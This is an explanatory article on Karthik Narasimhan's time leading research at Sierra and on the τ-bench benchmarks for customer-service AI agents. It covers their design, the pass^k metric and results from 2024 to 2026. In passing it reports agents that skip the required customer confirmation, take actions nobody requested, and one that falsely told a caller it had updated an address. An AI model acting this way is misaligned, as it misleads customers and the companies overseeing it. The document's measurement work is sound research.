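# Karthik Narasimhan's work as head of research at Sierra

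## What was Narasimhan's role at Sierra, and when did he hold it?

Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was head of research at Sierra from 2023 to 2025. Sierra is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for customer service. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of OpenAI, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, founded it in 2023. Narasimhan's best-known work there is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which his team published in June 2024. It tests whether an agent can serve a customer, use a company's software and follow the company's rules, and whether it can do so again when given the same problem. He has since co-authored several successors, some after he left the job.

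### Before Sierra

Narasimhan works on programs that use language to decide what to do. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 2017, spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting research scientist and joined Princeton in 2018, according to his Princeton faculty profile. At OpenAI he co-authored the first GPT paper, which showed that training a network to predict the next word of a text prepares it to learn many other language tasks.

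At Princeton his research turned toward agents. ReAct (2022) had a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a search, so that each result could inform the next step. Tree of Thoughts (2023) let a model try several lines of reasoning and backtrack from those that failed. He also helped build WebShop (2022), which tests agents on a simulated shopping site, and SWE-bench (2023), which tests whether models can write code that resolves real problem reports from software projects.

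All of this was joint work, and some of the collaborators also worked on τ-bench, Sierra's first benchmark. Shunyu Yao, its first author, had also been first author of ReAct and Tree of Thoughts. Noah Shinn, its second author, had led the work on Reflexion (2023), with Yao and Narasimhan as co-authors. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on its failures before trying again. The group therefore already had considerable experience in building agents and finding their faults.

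### What Sierra sells

Sierra builds agents that answer calls and messages for large companies. Unlike conventional support chatbots, which mostly answer questions, these agents can also take actions, such as opening a ticket for a customer who wants to return something for a refund (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

This kind of program is called a language agent. A language model decides what the agent says and which actions it takes in other software. A tool call is an action the agent takes by calling a function in that software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund.

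Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of boots. The program gives the language model the customer's message, the company's written rules and a list of available functions. The model's input doesn't include the company's records, so it first asks for an order number. It then writes a tool call, which consists of a function's name and the values to put into it (here, "look up order" and the number). Ordinary software runs the function and returns the item, price, delivery date and payment card from the database. The model compares these facts with the rules. If the company accepts returns for thirty days and refunds only the original card, and the boots arrived three weeks ago, the model explains the terms and asks the customer to confirm. It then writes a second tool call, which changes the database by registering the return. The agent tells the customer where to send the boots only after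 that.

An error in that second call is more serious than a clumsy sentence, because a wrong refund moves money and a wrong cancellation may be hard to undo.

An agent's domain policy is the set of written company rules it must follow. These rules matter most when they conflict with what the customer wants. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a test built around an invented bank, describes a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the customer's transaction history, the bank's rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that froze the card would seem helpful in the conversation but handle the case incorrectly.

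Sierra's commercial product has more parts than a basic agent that loops through a model, rules and functions. In the June 2024 post that introduced Sierra's *τ-Bench* benchmark, Narasimhan wrote that most agents at the time were fairly simple programs built on either ReAct or function calling, a model's built-in way of producing tool calls in a fixed format. He wrote that Sierra's agents also had a development kit, in which programmers specify how the agent should behave, and additional language models that supervise the first one. The 2024 test results describe the simple kind of agent, not the product Sierra was selling.

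The company now also offers Ghostwriter, an AI system that builds, tests and deploys a customer-service agent once a client has set its goals and limits.

### The company's size, and how much of it to credit to research

On November 23, 2026, Taylor and Bavor announced in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that they were raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. They said annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing contracts, was more than $400 million. Sierra has hundreds of clients, including JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and the health insurer Cigna. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* that, by the company's count, almost half of the Fortune 50, the largest American companies by revenue, are customers.

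Clients pay Sierra for results, such as a resolved customer problem or an insurance claim seen through to payment, rather than for usage. Sierra therefore has a direct financial interest in reliability, because it earns little from an agent that holds long conversations without resolving anything.

None of these figures is a good measure of Narasimhan's research. Sacra, a market-research firm, puts Sierra's valuation at $4.5 billion in October 2024 and $10 billion in September 2025, so two thirds of the present $30 billion was added in the last months of his stated term or after it. Taylor and Bavor attribute the company's lead to its pricing, a platform that any team can use and flexible partnerships with clients, and do not mention benchmarks.

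Research may still have contributed to the platform. Narasimhan wrote in 2024 that Sierra planned to use τ-bench to help select and tune the models behind its agents. Sierra has not published figures showing how much difference this made.

### What the job was

Public descriptions of the role give little detail. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) lists all four of its authors at Sierra and does not mention Princeton. The show notes in Metacast's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful* credit the paper to a Sierra research team "led by Karthik Narasimhan". In his own post, Narasimhan mentioned two other projects of the team: new ways to specify what an agent should do, and new "cognitive architectures", meaning arrangements of memory, reasoning and action around a language model. He had co-authored CoALA, a general scheme for such arrangements,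 in 2023.

The benchmarks are the part of his job that outsiders can inspect. Sierra has not disclosed how many people he managed or how much say he had in the commercial product.

### The dates

The only end date comes from Narasimhan himself. In *Karthik Narasimhan*, a first-person biography on the website of Snorkel AI, which produces training data and benchmarks for AI developers, he says he was head of research at Sierra from 2023 to 2025.

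Some other pages seem to contradict him. On December 30, 2025, his homepage, *Karthik R. Narasimhan*, still listed him as head of research at Sierra and "on sabbatical" from Princeton. That would fit a departure in the last days of the year, or equally well an earlier one if he hadn't updated the page. The latter looks possible because the newest work in the page's research highlights is from 2024, although he and his colleagues published a successor to τ-bench in June 2025.

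Sierra's author page, *Karthik Narasimhan*, is even further out of date. It listed him as head of research in April 2026 and still did on August 27. Companies seldom update the author pages attached to old blog posts, so the page is weak evidence against the date Narasimhan himself gave.

The 2026 papers support his version. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated March 17 that tests agents in spoken conversations, lists three authors at Sierra but lists Narasimhan only at Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university research initiative. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi and colleagues), from the same month, also gives him a different affiliation from the other four authors. If he had still run research at Sierra, he would have had little reason to leave the company's name off.

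In July 2026, Narasimhan's Princeton faculty profile mentioned neither Sierra nor a leave of absence, but it may have been out of date, since the latest event it listed was an award from 2022.

Narasimhan most likely held the post from 2023 to 2025, but the months he started and left are uncertain. Neither he nor Sierra appears to have announced his departure, and neither has given a public reason for it. He may have left because a sabbatical ended, but that is a guess.

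He continued to work with the company. In September 2026 he co-authored *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can build a customer-service agent from a client's records. The four authors share a single affiliation line, "Sierra, Princeton University", so it is unclear who belongs to which institution. They thank Bavor for his continued support.

### Work alongside and after Sierra

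Narasimhan also studies the reliability of agents that write and repair software, in work at Princeton supported by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan*, the project will produce benchmarks, tests and metrics for how reliable and consistent such agents are, with particular attention to possible catastrophic failures. A coding agent deleting a company's live data would be one example. The project is modeled on ToolEmu, a research system in which a language model imitates software tools so that researchers can watch an agent make a dangerous mistake without causing real harm.

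Narasimhan's Schmidt Sciences award probably overlapped with his job at Sierra, so it would be wrong to present the project as a change of direction after he left. The project was on Schmidt Sciences' website by August 1, 2025. In April of that year, a list of projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* included a closely matching title, on the robustness and controllability of agents for software engineering, without a researcher's name.

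The grants are modest by AI industry standards. Adams reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* that Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program started with $10 million for 27 projects, or about $370,000 each if divided equally. Granted AI, a grants database, lists Narasimhan as a recipient. Schmidt Sciences now lists his project under the name Science of Trustworthy AI.

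His connection with Snorkel AI is looser. In October 2026 the company listed him under the heading "Technical advisors and distinguished affiliates", together with academics from Stanford, Brown and Ohio State. The heading doesn't show whether he is an advisor or an affiliate. The company does work close to his own, and has committed $30 million to a grants program that pays for new benchmarks and looks for weaknesses in existing ones.

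### How much he has said in public

Narasimhan's tests became well known, but he left few statements of his own from his years at Sierra. The papers have several authors and don't separate his opinions from those of his co-authors. The June 2024 post is the main text under his name alone, and the press relied heavily on it. SiliconANGLE and VentureBeat's *Sierra's new benchmark reveals how well AI agents perform at real work* both quoted the same sentence, in which he called robust measurement of agents' performance and reliability "critical to their successful deployment". Talks or interviews in which he discusses the Sierra work are hard to find. The podcast that credited his team had Bavor as its guest.

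Narasimhan's published concern at Sierra was whether agents work reliably. In the post, he asked whether an agent will collect the right information over a long conversation, follow complicated rules and behave the same way across millions of interactions. He named "peace of mind for the company deploying it" among the benefits. He did not discuss power-seeking, deliberate deception by AI systems or large-scale misuse there. His academic research covers harm a little more. His homepage lists a 2023 paper on toxic output from ChatGPT, and the Schmidt Sciences project explicitly addresses catastrophic failure.

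## How did his team measure whether a customer-service agent is reliable?

Narasimhan's team had a language model play the customer, let the agent work on an invented company's database, and then checked whether the database was in the correct state. They ran each case several times, because an agent that handles a return correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

### What earlier tests left out

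In his June 2024 post, Narasimhan argued that existing tests of agents had two main faults. They gave the agent everything it needed to know in one instruction, whereas a real customer reveals it bit by bit. They also mostly reported average performance, which is a poor guide to whether an agent would succeed again at a task it had just completed. His examples were WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites, AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, and SWE-bench, which he had helped build.

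Narasimhan wanted agents to handle long exchanges with both people and software, follow company rules, and behave consistently at scale. Drawing on Sierra's experience with live agents, he made these three qualities his requirements for a realistic test.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge in the τ-bench paper that researchers had already simulated customers using hand-written rules or crowd workers. With a language model, the team could describe a customer in a few sentences of English and get a slightly different, natural-sounding conversation on every run. They needed that variation to measure how consistently the agent performed.

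### How a test conversation works

τ-bench has two invented companies, a retailer and an airline. The retailer's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The team designed the databases, tools and policies by hand, simplifying real ones, and used GPT-4 to help write the code that filled the databases. They then wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

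The agent receives the domain policy and can access the company's database only through tools, 15 for the retailer and 13 for the airline. Some tools only look up records, while others change them. A few of the company's rules are built into the tools. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, with no warning if the agent gets the allowance wrong.

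A language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer. The 2024 experiments used a version of GPT-4. The simulator receives its instructions and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. It opens with a request, answers questions and ends the conversation when the matter seems closed. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls.

A program then scores the run with two checks. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer had asked for. Each check yields 1 or 0, and the reward is their product, so an agent that fails either check gets no credit.

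Scoring is fast and objective because no person or language model has to read the conversation. However, the method works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. If the instructions left out which card the customer prefers, the simulator might choose a different one on each run, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. The team therefore tested each draft with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never solved.

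### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

One retail task shows how much can go wrong in a small request. Mei Davis wants to return a stainless-steel water bottle from an order she has received, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions are to raise both requests together. If she can have only one, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. She is also described as in debt, sad and "very brief".

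The customer has to choose between the return and the exchange, because the store's policy allows only one or the other on a delivered order. The agent has to find her account and the order, look up the cheaper beds and chairs, and calculate the savings. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The agent should explain that she can't do both, give her the two amounts and get her agreement. It should then make a single change to the database, recording the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card.

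To pass, the agent must make only that change and include both "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It can look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes. It scores zero if it processes the exchange, refunds to a different payment method or never mentions the smaller sum.

An agent can also pass while breaking a rule. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that files the return without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Im (2026) reports in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that another research group studied a later version of the airline test and found that 8 to 17% of the database-changing calls were hidden policy violations even though the final database was correct.

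### Counting repeated success

To measure consistency, the team introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Researchers who test code-writing models commonly use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

pass@k makes sense for code because a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run automatic checks on them and keep one that works. A customer-service agent can't issue ten refunds and keep the right one.

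Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k of those n attempts. C(c, k) is then the number of picks that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) the number that contain only failures. The two measures are:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they would be right on average if the experiment were repeated many times. Raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k would tend to overestimate pass^k.

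If an agent attempts two tasks eight times each and succeeds every time at the first but only four times at the second, its pass^1, or ordinary success rate, is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. Pass^4 requires four runs of a task to all succeed. There are 70 ways to pick four runs out of eight. For the first task, all 70 contain only successes, but for the second only one does, so pass^4 is the average of 1 and 1/70, or about 0.51. Pass@4 requires at least one success among the four runs. Only one of the 70 picks for the second task contains no successes, so pass@4 for the same conversations is about 0.99.

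The repeated runs differ less than real customers would. Every run of the Mei Davis task has the same customer, order and instructions, and only the wording of the conversation changes. The team also set the agent's model to choose its most likely words each time and let the customer simulator vary, so most of the variation probably began with the simulator. Narasimhan described pass^8 as the chance of resolving eight cases of the same issue "with different customers", which somewhat overstates what the test measures, because eight real people with the same problem would differ in their orders, their patience and what they remembered to mention.

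Repeating the tests also costs money. A retail conversation with GPT-4o as the agent cost about 61 cents, of which 38 cents was for the agent and the rest for the simulated customer. At that price, running all 115 retail tasks eight times would cost about $560.

### What the agents scored in 2024

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models, with at least three runs per task for the main results. All but Llama 3 used function calling. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded (pass^1) for seven of them.

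| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7 | 32.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Large | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 10.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.8 | 14.4 |

The press repeated the finding that even the best agent, GPT-4o, succeeded less than 50% of the time. Its average of 48.2% gives the two companies equal weight, although the retailer has more than twice as many tasks. If each task counts equally, the average is about 53%. The difference hardly changes the practical conclusion, since no company would want an agent that failed almost half its customers.

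Mixtral did far better on the airline tasks than on the retail ones, even though the airline tasks are harder. This may be because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse and change nothing, so an agent that does very little can pass them.

GPT-4o's pass^1 on the retail tasks was 61.2%, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61.2% chance of success on each attempt, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612^8). If it had always solved 61.2% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61.2%. The actual result was between these two figures because GPT-4o could solve some tasks almost every time, but many of its successes came on tasks that it would fail on another run.

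The team also compared ways of building the agent. Function calling did better than Yao and Narasimhan's ReAct, which in turn did better than the same setup without written reasoning. The team left out two of their other methods, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, as unsuited to live service. Reflexion depends on trying again after a failure, but a real agent usually has one chance with a customer. Planning methods such as Tree of Thoughts might keep the customer waiting too long.

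Narasimhan concluded that agents of this simple kind were not reliable enough, but gave no τ-bench score for Sierra's more elaborate ones.

### Why the agents failed

To learn why the agent failed, Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o run of each retail task and read the 40 that failed. Four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the team then fixed, and the other 36 came from the agent's mistakes.

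In about 20 of them, the agent either entered the wrong details in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a dimmer one, preferably powered by a mains adapter rather than a battery or USB. The agent chose the right kind of action but failed to find the one lamp in stock that met the request. Weaker models made cruder mistakes. GPT-3.5 made about two calls per task with an order, product or customer number that didn't exist, compared with roughly one every two tasks for GPT-4o.

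In nine failures, the agent made the wrong decision by misunderstanding or ignoring the company's rules. The retailer allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect all the items before acting. One agent exchanged the first item straight away, so it couldn't exchange the second.

In the remaining seven, the agent did only part of what the customer wanted. For example, a customer asked the agent to correct a wrong address on all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Tasks that required more changes to the database were generally harder.

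This breakdown covers only 36 cases, from one model at one company. It also probably understates the difficulty of following rules, because the retailer's rules are mostly common sense. The team showed this by running the agents without the domain policy. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there depended little on the written rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33.2% (slightly different from the figure in the main results) to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, apparently because it had made little use of the policy when it had it. The airline score is therefore a much better guide to whether an agent can follow a company's rules.

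Some failures may also be caused by the simulated customer, which might forget an instruction or mislead the agent. For the version of the paper published in 2025, the team compared four ways of running the simulator and read 50 failed airline conversations for each. They attributed only one or two in every 50 to the simulator. But they held the agent to a strict standard. In the lamp case, the customer accepted the agent's recommendation without checking it, and the team still counted the failure as the agent's. They reasoned that real customers also make mistakes and don't know the company's rules, and that a good agent has to cope with this.

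### Scores on the same two companies in 2026

Agents now do far better on these tasks. Sierra wrote in *τ-knowledge* (2026), a post about one of the later tests, that leading models routinely exceed 80% on both the retail and airline tasks. The most detailed recent figures come from Google DeepMind's *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran several models on both sets of tasks in September as a baseline for studying how agents respond to bad advice.

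| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.7 | 90.0 |

The airline test has only 50 tasks, so the gap between 86% and 90% is two tasks, and the order of the new models means little. The rise since 2024 is far too large to explain that way, but part of it may come from changes to the test. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, warns in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had known faults, such as wrong answer keys. Some of GPT-4o's failures may therefore have been correct behavior. Sierra announced corrections to the tasks in *τ³-Bench* (2026), after audits by outsiders including Amazon.

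Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. OpenRouter, a company that routes users' requests to many models, runs the test continuously with the same older Google model as the customer. In *τ²-Bench: Airline*, OpenRouter (2026) reports a top score of only 80.0%, for GPT-5.1, in data from December 3, 2026. It cautions that a different customer model would shift the scores, so figures from different papers rarely match.

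Even small models now score higher than the leading models of 2024. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on getting more out of models that run on a user's own computer, reports that a small version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, scored 67.5% on retail with the benchmark's standard agent and 76.3% inside a more elaborate program. These figures come from one run per task, but they give some support to Narasimhan's view that an agent's design matters as well as its model. Better models probably still account for most of the progress, since Wu and colleagues reached nearly 90% with a publicly available test setup.

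An agent's average success rate doesn't show how consistent it is. If the average is 90%, pass^8 could be as low as 43%, if every task were equally hard for the agent, or as high as 90%, if it always solved the same nine tasks in ten. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives results from repeated runs on the airline tasks without known faults. GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time and scored 0.829 out of 1 for how consistently repeated runs of a task had the same outcome.

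## How were the tests extended to active customers, company documents and phone calls?

In the retail and airline tests, the customer can only converse with the agent, the agent is given all the rules, and the conversation is typed. Narasimhan co-authored three further tests that each remove one of these simplifications. In τ²-bench, customers have to fix things themselves, in τ-Knowledge, the agent must find the rules in a bank's documents, and in τ-Voice, the conversation is a phone call.

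### Customers who have to act

A phone company usually can't turn off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so its agent has to talk the customer through it. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built *τ²-Bench* to test agents on this kind of problem. They call the setting dual control because both the agent and the customer can make changes. Sierra announced the test in June 2025, and the paper gives Narasimhan's affiliation as Sierra.

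The agent works for an invented mobile phone company and has 13 tools for reading and changing accounts. The simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. Half of these read the phone's state, such as its status bar, and half change it.

Suppose a customer abroad can't use mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode and roaming is off for the line. The agent can look up the line in the company's records, which the customer can't see, but only the customer can see the phone. When the agent asks about airplane mode, the customer checks the phone with one tool and turns the mode off with another. The data still doesn't work, so the agent enables roaming with its own tool, and the phone can then connect without the customer doing anything more.

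Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action someone takes. "Partially observable" means that each party sees only some of the situation, and "decentralized" means that each party acts on what it has seen. The main parts are:

- The state, S, combines the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation.
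- Each side has its own set of actions, A, consisting of messages and tool calls. Only one side acts per turn.
- Each side has its own observations, O, which are the results of its tool calls and the other side's messages.
- The transition function, T, takes the state and an action and gives the new state and what the parties observe.
- The reward function, R, turns the state into a score between 0 and 1.

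In the example, the agent succeeds only if the phone has a working data connection at the end, so it gets no credit for good advice the customer didn't follow.

The team wrote the original retail and airline tasks by hand, but a program assembles the telecom tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a check that the fix worked. For airplane mode, these would turn the mode on, turn it off and confirm that the phone has service. The program picks at most one fault from each of 15 groups, so no task contains two faults that can't occur together. It then confirms that the fixes solve the problem and that all of them are needed. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the team chose 114 with a balanced range of difficulty. The mock phone also made the simulated customer more predictable, because the customer could report only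 what the phone showed.

The telecom tasks were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of attempts, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 42% in telecom, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 49%.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the customer, the team gave the agent both sets of tools and let it do the repair alone. Working alone, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher, at about 52%, and o4-mini scored 25 points higher, at about 67%. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck, more so than reasoning.

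The evidence supports this only in part. An agent working alone also received a ticket that summarized the problem and stated what would count as success, so it had less to find out. Even when working alone, the two models failed between a third and a half of the tasks. Long repairs were evidently difficult in themselves, since the models almost never completed repairs of more than seven steps with a customer, and working alone helped much less than it did on short repairs.

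The best models have since scored about 99% on the telecom test, according to *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. In June 2026 the company replaced the telecom test in its overall index of model intelligence with the harder banking test from τ-Knowledge, to better distinguish the leading models.

### Rules scattered through a bank's documents

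The telecom agent still receives its instructions and tools at the start, but in a real company the relevant rule may be in one of hundreds of manuals, product descriptions and internal procedures. Shi and colleagues designed τ-Knowledge, published in March 2026, to test whether an agent can find and apply such rules during a conversation. The paper presumably lists Narasimhan's affiliation as Princeton rather than Sierra.

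The invented bank has 698 documents, with about 195,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right procedure may not learn that it can do what the customer needs.

Language models first drew up a structured list of products, with their fees, rates and limits, and then turned it into articles. The team wrote the tasks with the models' help, and two reviewers who hadn't worked on a task checked its answer and its list of necessary documents. Some customers reveal new facts partway through a task. In one example, the agent freezes three debit cards and the customer then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket.

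In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, and the agent can discover this only by reading both policies. Many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

Agents could search by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or with ordinary command-line tools on a folder of files. The command line worked best on average. Shi and colleagues also ran the agents with exactly the right documents supplied, to separate search errors from reasoning errors. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with each model at its high reasoning setting.

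| Model | Command-line search | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7 | 33.3 |

Better search would have helped Gemini 3 Pro a lot but GPT-5.2 only a little. Every model still failed at least 60% of the time when given the right documents, so search doesn't explain most of the failures. The best score from giving a model all 698 documents at once was about 12%, which suggests that the irrelevant documents were a serious distraction.

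Shi and colleagues also had language models explain why conversations failed, then grouped the explanations. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unfounded assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. In about 14.5%, the agent misjudged how the bank's products affected one another. In about 4%, the agent trusted the customer too much. One agent credited money to a customer who said the bank had approved a dispute, although the bank's system showed that the dispute was still under review. These percentages are rough because they depend on one model's explanation of another's failures.

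Consistency was poor, with a best pass^4 (success in all four attempts) of 13.4%. GPT-5.2 with command-line search did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long, which would matter a great deal to a waiting customer.

Sierra reported that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had raised the best pass^1 from 25.5% to 37.4%. It made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2 (9.1 per task, compared with 19.4), but they were more precise. The strongest agents also searched again when the customer brought up something new, while the weakest searched only once, at the start. Some models took the right actions but spoiled the result by adding others the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a new card.

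Sierra also wrote that pass^4 had more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The 9.3% came from the setup with the best pass^1 in March. Compared with the best pass^4 in the paper, 13.4%, the increase is about 50%. The May runs also let each model choose freely among the search methods, so better models may not account for all of the progress.

Scores have continued to rise. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, the leaders at the start of December 2026 were Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, so the best models still fail nearly half the time. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the May results, because in August Artificial Analysis adopted Sierra's revised tasks and a corrected grading program. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its index with a test of broader business workflows whose tasks are private.

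### Phone calls

τ-Voice, by Ray and colleagues, extended the tests to phone calls, in which people interrupt, mumble and talk over street noise. It reused 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks and checked whether the agent had solved the caller's problem. Earlier tests of spoken conversation seldom checked this, while τ-bench and τ²-bench did but used only text. The paper, also from March 2026, gives Narasimhan's affiliation as Princeton.

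The calls are full-duplex, so both sides can listen and speak at the same time. The program divides each call into 200-millisecond steps, and in each step the caller and the agent both send that much audio, which may be silence. If one side stops because of an interruption, the program discards the rest of that side's prepared speech. The simulation doesn't have to run at the speed of a real call, because the voice services measure time by the audio they receive. The program can therefore wait for a slower, more capable language model to decide what the caller does next.

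That model, GPT-4.1, writes the caller's words, including the odd "um", and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud. In the realistic condition, the program adds background noise, brief dropouts and coughs, and gives callers varied accents. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or say "mm-hmm". The clean condition has American accents and no noise or interruptions, but the audio is still phone quality.

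In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Google's voice agent completed 31% in clean audio and 26% in the realistic condition, OpenAI's completed 49% and 35%, and xAI's completed 51% and 38%.

The comparison with GPT-5 probably exaggerates the effect of speech. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, which the voice agents could not do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason that way, scored 54% in text, three points above xAI's result with clean audio. When the audio was clean, much of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents may therefore have come from weaker reasoning. The paper gives only single-attempt success rates, so it doesn't show whether a voice agent that handled a call well would do so again.

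Ray and colleagues added the difficulties one at a time in the retail tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Noise added | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Accents added | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Interruptions and other natural turn-taking added | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents reduced performance the most on average, but nearly all of the decline was in OpenAI's and xAI's systems. An agent with xAI's weakness would serve some customers much worse than others. The accents were synthetic, so the results are only a rough guide to how the agents would perform with real speakers. Small differences in the table also mean little, as xAI's apparent improvement with interruptions suggests.

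The agents also had different conversational faults. OpenAI's agent replied reliably, but it also reacted to nearly every cough, murmur and remark the caller made to someone else. xAI's ignored more of these but interrupted the caller on 84% of turns.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls to see what went wrong. Of these, 43 came from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents couldn't, even in clean audio. The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents could do in clean audio but not in the realistic condition. The reviewers attributed 34 failures in the first group (79%) and 43 in the second (90%) to the agent, and the rest to the simulated caller.

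Of the 77 failures they blamed on agents, 29 were logic errors and 26 were transcription errors. Many calls failed at the identity check because the agent got a name or email address wrong even after the caller had spelled it out. In 12 cases the agent made something up. One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call, an error that better speech recognition alone would not have fixed.

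Voice agents improved quickly after the paper. Sierra reported that the best score had risen from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% for an April 2026 xAI model that could reason during the call. Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for what appears to be the same xAI model, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, so the improvement may be smaller than Sierra reported.

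By November 2026, Phonic 1 had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, at 79.9%. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had 74.5%, from a single trial, and Grok Voice 3.0 had 71.6%. The best voice agents have come close to the 85% that GPT-5 scored in text.

### τ³-bench and the work after Narasimhan

On March 18, 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which combines τ-Knowledge and τ-Voice with corrections to the older retail, airline and telecom tasks. Sierra credits Anthropic and Amazon with some of the corrections.

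Victor Barres, a Sierra researcher with a background in computational cognitive science, now leads the work on the τ-bench family, according to his website. He was joint first author of τ²-bench in 2025 and co-authored both later papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, accepted all three papers for 2026 and selected τ²-bench as a spotlight paper.

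The voice test already has a second version, τ-Voice 2.0. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 50 tasks for each of the three companies and uses GPT-5.5 as the caller, and its scores aren't comparable with those of the first version. Artificial Analysis also runs the banking tasks as phone calls. In another of its tests, τ-Entity, the agent phones a customer to collect one exact detail, such as an email address or the name of a medication. The agent passes a task only if it records the detail correctly in three calls, one with ordinary audio, one with heavy noise on the line and one with heavily distorted speech.

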